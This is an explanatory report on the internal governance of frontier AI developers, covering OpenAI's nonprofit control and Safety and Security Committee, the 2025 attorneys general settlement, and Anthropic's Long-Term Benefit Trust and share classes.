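# How the internal governance of frontier AI developers could change, and what the record suggests

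## Who decides at an AI developer, and five ways this could change

An AI company's internal governance consists of the people, bodies and rules that determine which models it trains, which ones its staff may use, which ones it releases, and who can block these decisions. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability at the time. The main American-owned frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

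Frontier AI developers plan for harms that few other businesses have to consider. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on extreme risks, covers "severe harm", meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the decision to build or release a model that might contribute to such harm rests, as in an ordinary business, with managers, a board, and whoever elects the board.

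### Boards, votes and duties

A board of directors is the small group legally responsible for a company as a whole. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, and otherwise lets management run the business. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so whoever controls that election can change the board and, through it, the chief executive. This formal power may not be decisive in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

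Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Courts give directors a lot of room in business decisions, so the duty seldom dictates a particular choice. But a director of an ordinary company who wants to hold back a profitable product for the benefit of people outside the company still has to explain why this is good for the company in the long run.

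A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have more freedom on this point. They must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public mission. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains this duty in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's commercial arm has been a PBC since October 2025. PBC status permits directors to make a costly refusal to release a model, but it hardly compels them to. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, members of the public have no right of their own to sue over the balance the directors strike.

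Control of a company depends as much on votes as on directors' duties. A controlled company is a listed company in which one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. American stock exchanges exempt such companies from some rules, including the rule that most directors must be independent. The other shareholders can complain or sell, but they cannot outvote the controlling holder. A holder can have most of the votes without owning most of the company, because a company may issue shares that carry many votes each.

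Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, Stokel-Walker reports, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI's business. At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, a parent company or a founder has final authority.

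### From the training run to the release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment, or release (use by customers or the public). Internal deployment carries its own risks because a model can write the company's code and run its experiments before any customer sees it.

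Researchers first propose a design and a scale for a new model. A large training run ties up computing capacity that other projects want, so the head of research and the chief executive normally decide whether to go ahead, and the board may see the decision only as part of a budget. Safety staff have little to test at this stage. OpenAI's framework applies mainly to deployments, and the company reviews an unfinished model only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a named employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant development decisions as well as deployments. Management can also stop a run that has begun. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable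 models in connection with a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Both of these policies are safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer specifies the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. The central element of such a document is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI). A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level.

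OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was by then rewriting its safety framework, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Still, a threshold constrains a developer only as much as the rules on who may change it. At OpenAI, an advisory group recommends changes and the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the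 Trust.

Somebody also has to judge whether a model has crossed the line, and test scores rarely settle this. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of models grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. In November 2026 the company told investors in a filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". In a technical report dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The first rests on a forecast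 and the second on a judgement about one model, and Anthropic itself made both.

Outsiders know the least about internal deployment. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI's staff observed failures that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, then built new tests and closer monitoring before restoring limited use. The public learned of this afterwards, from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, as it describes in its *Risk Report* (2026). But its policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Staff may therefore have been using the model for weeks before the public sees the analysis.

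The release procedure is more elaborate. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are enough. It may recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

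OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above management and can demand reports and review decisions. Under the 2025 framework, the board may reverse a decision. The SSC is now part of the nonprofit, and Stokel-Walker notes that a memorandum with California's attorney general gives the committee explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

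Anthropic works from Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Its experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards, with one exception. Both must approve the report if a major argument for going ahead is that other developers' models impose similar risks anyway. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on everyday release decisions.

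So in the normal case at both companies, a release goes ahead on the chief executive's decision unless somebody higher up steps in.

### Five possible futures

Two questions help sort the possible changes: who has the final say, and can anyone independent of management overrule that decision? A body is independent to the extent that management does not choose its members, control their income, or keep them from learning what they need to know. Independence can be partial. Many directors of the OpenAI Foundation, for example, also sit on the board of the business they oversee.

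| Future | Who has the final say? | Can anyone independent of management overrule? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding internal oversight | A body within the company's structure that does not answer to management | Yes, and it does so when needed |
| Advisory oversight | Management, after consulting the oversight bodies | Perhaps on paper, but not in practice |
| Founder or parent control | A founder or an owning company | No |
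| Outside rules | Management, within limits that a law or an agreement among developers fixes | Yes, whoever enforces the law or agreement, but only on the points it covers |
| State direction | A government, alone or together with the company | Yes, the government |

The clearest sign of binding internal oversight would be a board committee publicly blocking a release that the chief executive wanted. Less visible signs would be a committee with its own technical staff, or a rule requiring the committee's approval before a decision rather than after it. Anthropic took a modest step in this direction in April 2026. According to the version history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which is still short of the power to block a release.

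Outsiders can't easily tell advisory oversight from this, because the same committees exist in both. The signs that oversight is only advisory are mostly forms of neglect, such as an unstaffed committee, trustees' seats that stay empty for months, or members who learn of a launch from the announcement.

Signs of founder or parent control would include a single holder with most of the votes, a founder who replaces directors after a disagreement, or a parent company that sets a launch date over the objections of the laboratory's safety staff. This differs from advisory oversight when the board objects, because an ordinary chief executive can lose the dispute, while a founder with a majority of the votes can change the board.

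Signs that outside rules are changing a developer's governance would include a law that names a responsible officer, a fine for a missed report, or a company policy that follows the wording of a statute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is an example of the last, written to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It makes one OpenAI entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the Californian law, and gives the directors of another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversight of risk for European purposes. Proposals are much weaker evidence because they aren't binding. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out principles for legislation and describes the company's voluntary steps towards them.

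Under state direction, officials take part in a developer's particular decisions, whereas outside rules set general terms in advance. Signs of state direction would include a requirement that an official approve each release, a government order to supply a model to the armed forces, or a public shareholding that comes with a vote on what the company trains. A law that requires every developer to publish a safety framework would be an outside rule.

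One company can combine several of these. OpenAI already has a chief executive who decides by default, a committee with the power to halt a release, and a policy written for regulators. The mix may also vary by stage, with legal limits on release and almost none on internal use. Developers could also differ from one another, since a company under a founder's control and one under a trust could respond quite differently to the same law.

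### When an event is evidence

An event is evidence for one future over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. One would expect such a pause both from a company whose board can force the chief executive to wait and from one whose chief executive is cautious and answers to nobody. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold models back, but it barely helps distinguish binding from advisory oversight. A pause that the board imposed on a reluctant chief executive would be strong evidence of binding oversight, because it should almost never happen under advisory oversight.

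The facts that would best distinguish one case from another are usually hidden. Companies do not normally publish the minutes of board and committee meetings, which would show who objected and what came of it. Trust agreements, which set out how trustees are chosen and who can amend their powers, often stay private, as do contracts with investors, suppliers of computing power and governments. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge the quality of a company's governance because the law requires companies to disclose so little. A stock-market listing helps somewhat. The founders' 50.1% at Anthropic, for example, comes from its prospectus.

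Because of this secrecy, the public record can make a board look weaker or stronger than it is. A committee may privately talk a chief executive out of a launch, or management may drop a plan because it expects a refusal, and in neither case does a blocked release appear on the record. The absence of public vetoes is therefore weaker evidence of a powerless board than it seems. But a committee that never asks a hard question also leaves no vetoes on the record, and the company has a strong incentive to describe it as vigilant.

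Even simple facts about staffing can be hard to establish. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An outsider cannot easily tell whether a team has been dissolved or reorganised without knowing who now does the work and whom they report to.

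In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They are to examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Their work will probably reveal more about the models than about how the board deliberates.

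## OpenAI: a nonprofit board that controls a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still chooses every director of the business. The nonprofit's board has openly used its greatest power against management once, when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. He was back within five days. The legal rules have changed considerably since then, largely because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted, but it is less clear that a board that tried to dismiss the chief executive today would fare any better.

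### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 the nonprofit controlled the business outright. Investors could earn capped profits but elected no directors, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat. The directors chose their own successors and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) lists it alongside similar promises from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

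Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, from outside the company, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four members could remove the chief executive without holding a hearing or asking the investors.

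Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman on Friday 17 November. They told him on a video call and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as the board's chair. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

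On Saturday investors pressed the board to reinstate Altman. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. On Sunday Altman held talks at OpenAI's offices about returning, but they failed. That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. Reuters reported that day that some investors were considering suing the board (cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). Late on Tuesday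 OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers joined as a director.

The directors gave in even though no court had overruled them and the investors had no vote to do so. They could choose the chief executive, but they could not make employees work for that person. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, could offer them jobs doing much the same work. Employees also had their own money at stake, since investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors explained so little that employees had hardly any reason to take their side. Had the directors held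 out, they might have kept full legal control of the company but lost almost all of its staff. A lawsuit was probably a lesser threat, given how few rights the investors had.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the episode, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They noted that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important parties or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

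Trust and safety are hard to separate here, though, because a part-time board learns most of what it knows about safety from management. If it stops believing the chief executive, it has a safety problem even when no particular product is in dispute. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Musk's lawyer told the court that former directors had accused Altman of lying about safety processes, and that Sutskever had reported a pattern of lying to the board. Altman denied trying to deceive anyone and spoke of misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom.

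### What the attorneys general obtained in 2025

The nonprofit's legal control survived the crisis, but in December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end it. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder that funded work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general could intervene because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

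Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California reviewed the plan for about a year. OpenAI revised it, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for roughly 20 commitments. The commitments appear in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and in a similar statement from Delaware. The table draws on a comparison by Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers and AI policy advocates, some of whom used to work at OpenAI.

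| | Until October 2025 | OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Perhaps 9–19%, judging by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
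| Who governs AGI once it exists? | The nonprofit | The business | The business, subject to the powers in the first row |

The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation also holds a warrant for an undisclosed number of further shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better. The 26% stake already creates some of the same incentive, because the Foundation loses money if a delay lowers the company's value.

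The Foundation controls the public benefit corporation through a separate class of shares, called Class N. As long as it holds these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with limited exceptions, create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote. If it held 26% and voted against a removal, the others would need about 90% of their own votes (66.7 ÷ 74). If they succeeded, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

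The most unusual commitment is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation are under no such restriction. For example, if a three-month delay would allow better testing of a model but cost $5 billion in sales, OpenAI's directors may not treat the shareholders' loss as a reason to release the model sooner.

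This rule is less strict than it looks. A director who believes that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals, or that the company needs the revenue to fulfil its mission, can still weigh the $5 billion as part of the mission. The rule's reach also depends on which decisions count as "safety and security". OpenAI has not published its interpretation, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering matters such as lobbying.

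The chair of the Safety and Security Committee may not sit on the board of the business, but may attend its meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. The committee can order safety measures or halt a release. These powers don't depend on the company's own risk thresholds, so management cannot answer an objection just by showing that a model passed its tests. The California Attorney General's Office also obtained a promise of a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

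That contract is not public, and neither is the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know whether every major release needs the committee's consent in advance or whether the committee must step in to stop one. The difference matters a lot for part-time directors, because a consent requirement lets them wait until they are satisfied, whereas stepping in requires them to notice a problem and then confront management over it.

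### How far OpenAI has kept the agreements

Not For Private Gain (2026) graded 20 of the commitments in September 2026. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, generally because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three potentially noncompliant, one partly met and one uncertain, and left two open because their deadlines had not arrived. The "presumed" group includes the committee's approval right and the regular meetings with the attorneys general, about which almost nothing is public.

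One open item was a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Until September 2026 the only one was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, both heads of financial companies, to both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He is an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government on AI safety.

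The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published about a year after the restructuring, accepts that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. California's text refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025 and would have had to give up a seat on the company's board. Delaware requires only two directors who don't serve on both boards, and OpenAI now has two. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

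A company that wanted a docile committee would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, that rapidly improving AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He writes that joining is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment is a promising sign about the committee's membership, but by that standard it shows little about how the committee will act.

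Staffing looks worse. In November 2025 the committee's members were Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and all but Kolter were also directors of the business. They were part-time volunteers with no permanent staff, according to *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain still found no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated oversight staff. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive.

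The company must supply the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. If the committee has no staff of its own, neither a lack of money nor the agreements can explain it, so the Foundation's directors have either not asked for staff or not insisted. Company employees may also be doing the work without any public announcement, but the committee would then depend on people whose careers management controls.

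The independence of individual directors is another weak point. A majority of the company's board must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the board itself decides which relationships count. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are OpenAI customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the restructuring. A director who formally qualifies as independent may therefore still gain when OpenAI grows faster, although none of this shows that anyone voted for a bad reason.

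OpenAI also promised to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission. The first report was due by about the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and there is no public sign of one as of early December. If OpenAI has not published it, this is the easiest breach to establish, because anyone can check whether a public report exists.

### Is the settlement strong?

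Jennings said the resulting structure "requires primacy for safety and security". The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) likewise presents the concessions as a guarantee that OpenAI will put safety first and use its charitable assets as intended. At the Musk trial, one of OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the Foundation was probably the best-resourced nonprofit in the world and that two attorneys general oversaw it, KTVU reported. Kolter testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

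The critics partly agree with this. Whitmer, who helped write both of Not For Private Gain's assessments, told 80,000 Hours that the deal was clearly better than OpenAI's original proposal but bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. He most regrets that the nonprofit lost its claim to govern AGI, which the business may now sell like any other product. The campaign considers the committee's power to halt a release real, but doubts whether a handful of directors would use it against a product worth billions.

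The evidence on this question is mixed. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance, so it is at least active. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The OpenAI Foundation also presents its work to the public mainly through its grant programmes. If Taylor sees the Foundation this way, he is unlikely to hurry to build up a separate oversight staff.

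Some of the criticism goes too far. The *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for dropping references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. But the agreements preserve the legally binding mission, which is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI compliant on this point. The same assessment argues that expecting OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit was never realistic. That may turn out to be right, but there isn't enough evidence to tell from a year in which most of the committee's work was hidden.

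Agreements of this kind are worth more if someone enforces them, and California has shown it is willing to sue. In November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It quotes a sentence about loss of control that appears in Christiano's statement. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem common to every major AI laboratory, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

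Bonta's choice of laws may mean that the memorandum is hard to enforce when the complaint is about poor judgement rather than a missed deadline. A simpler explanation is that the unfair-competition law provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued to reverse its conversion to a for-profit business and have Altman removed. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, but no ruling on an appeal has been reported as of early December.

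The case was decided on timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. The outcome removed the most immediate private legal threat to the new structure, which for now leaves the two attorneys general as the main people who can hold the Foundation to its mission. Much of what the public knows about the committee comes from the trial, where Kolter and Taylor had to answer questions under oath.

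### What a stock market listing could change

The verdict also cleared an obstacle to selling shares to the public. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing but had not decided when to proceed, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, the terms of the 2025 agreements are the best guide.

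On those terms, a listing would not end the Foundation's control. The memorandum remains in force unless both sides agree in writing to terminate it, and new investors could buy shares that carry no right to elect directors. A listed OpenAI would presumably count as a controlled company, but the memorandum requires a majority of independent directors anyway.

The Foundation's board could, however, choose to surrender its powers by giving up the Class N shares, and nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the shares. This gives the attorney general time to object but no automatic veto, so the state might have to go to court to stop a determined board. Large investors could well ask for such a change, because their shares are riskier when a committee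 can halt the main product for reasons unrelated to profit.

Change could also be more gradual. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to 15%, the other shareholders would need about 78% of their own votes to remove a director, instead of 90%. Directors would also see the share price react to every delayed release, as would employees holding shares they could sell at any time. Employees defeated the board in 2023, when their threat to leave worked because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Anthropic, Google and others could make similar offers today, and the agreements with the attorneys general do not prevent this.

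In one respect, though, a stock market listing would make the mission easier to enforce. Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue directors for neglecting its public purpose, but in a private company they need to hold 2% of the shares. At the $852 billion valuation O'Brien gives, 2% of OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion. In a listed company, they need only 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Whitmer thinks such a suit would have a better chance at OpenAI than elsewhere, because the safety rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation.

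### Signs that the committee is independent

The committee's legal powers are already broad, so granting it more on paper would be little evidence of its independence. Stronger evidence would be the Foundation hiring technical staff and a lawyer who answer only to the committee, OpenAI publishing the contract that defines the approval right, or a majority of the committee's members holding no seat on the company's board. The Foundation has the power to do all of this today, and a board that wanted the committee only for show would have little reason to do it.

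The committee's decisions would be even better evidence, especially a refusal made over management's objections, with the reasons on record. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require the committee to document each important decision when it is made and show that it considered only the mission. The attorneys general could examine these records even if the public could not.

One way to assess the committee's oversight without waiting for a future dispute is to look at what it did in the months before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs, or what the members did if they knew.

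## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees own no part of the business and do not sit on its board, so the Trust is more separate from the company than the OpenAI Foundation, where nine of 11 directors also serve on the board they oversee. But the Trust has fewer powers. It chooses a majority of the company's directors, while the Foundation chooses all of OpenAI's, and it cannot halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can do. Anthropic's seven founders control the vote on the other three seats. If the trustees and the founders came into conflict, a single director might well decide the outcome.

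### How the Trust got its four seats

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, public benefit corporation status does not make directors answer to the public. Shareholders still elect them, so a director who neglects the mission risks little. Anthropic therefore created a new kind of share for the Trust, Class T, which carries the right to elect directors but no claim on profits. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of seats the Trust fills was to grow in steps. Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years.

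The Trust was slow to fill its seats. Its first director was Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, who joined in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, took a third seat. On 14 April the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees made up a majority of the board.

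That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board using the company's charter. Three of the six directors owed their seats to the Trust. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter then let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, Dario Amodei could have won a vote in which the Trust's three directors opposed the other three.

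Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust elects a majority as promised, which seems fair. The Trust got the right to a majority well before the September 2027 deadline, and nobody is known to have stopped it from replacing Kreps. But an empty seat favours management, and trustees who expected a serious dispute would presumably have filled it faster.

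### Who the trustees are

The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Only one of the five remains. This is the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists, are:

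- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and who joined in October, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported

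The fifth position was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic had announced, was no longer a trustee by October.

Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms, and must give the board's nominating committee advance notice of an appointment. Anthropic says trustees make the choice "in consultation with Anthropic". The company can therefore comment on the people who will oversee it, but it has no publicly known formal veto. Because terms last only a year, a trustee who wants a confrontation needs colleagues who are willing to reappoint them.

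None of the four current trustees became known for AI safety research, although Stubbs is a scientist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Technical expertise matters less for choosing directors than for judging a model. But trustees who cannot assess a risk themselves have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outsiders, and they may hesitate to replace a director over a technical dispute they only partly understand.

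### Five classes of share

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. That sale and a simultaneous private sale to suppliers raised about $117 billion for the company after fees. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September the company had asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

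| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General shareholder matters, including three board seats; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of this vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Election and removal of four directors | No |
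| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | General shareholder matters, including three board seats, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters, reportedly including disputes over one of the Trust's seats | No |

Buyers of Class A shares get one vote per share but almost no influence. Anthropic warns them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote (quoted in Lichtenberg). The founders also hold Class A shares, about 240 million each, which comes to roughly a tenth of the company. Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under proxies the charities cannot revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

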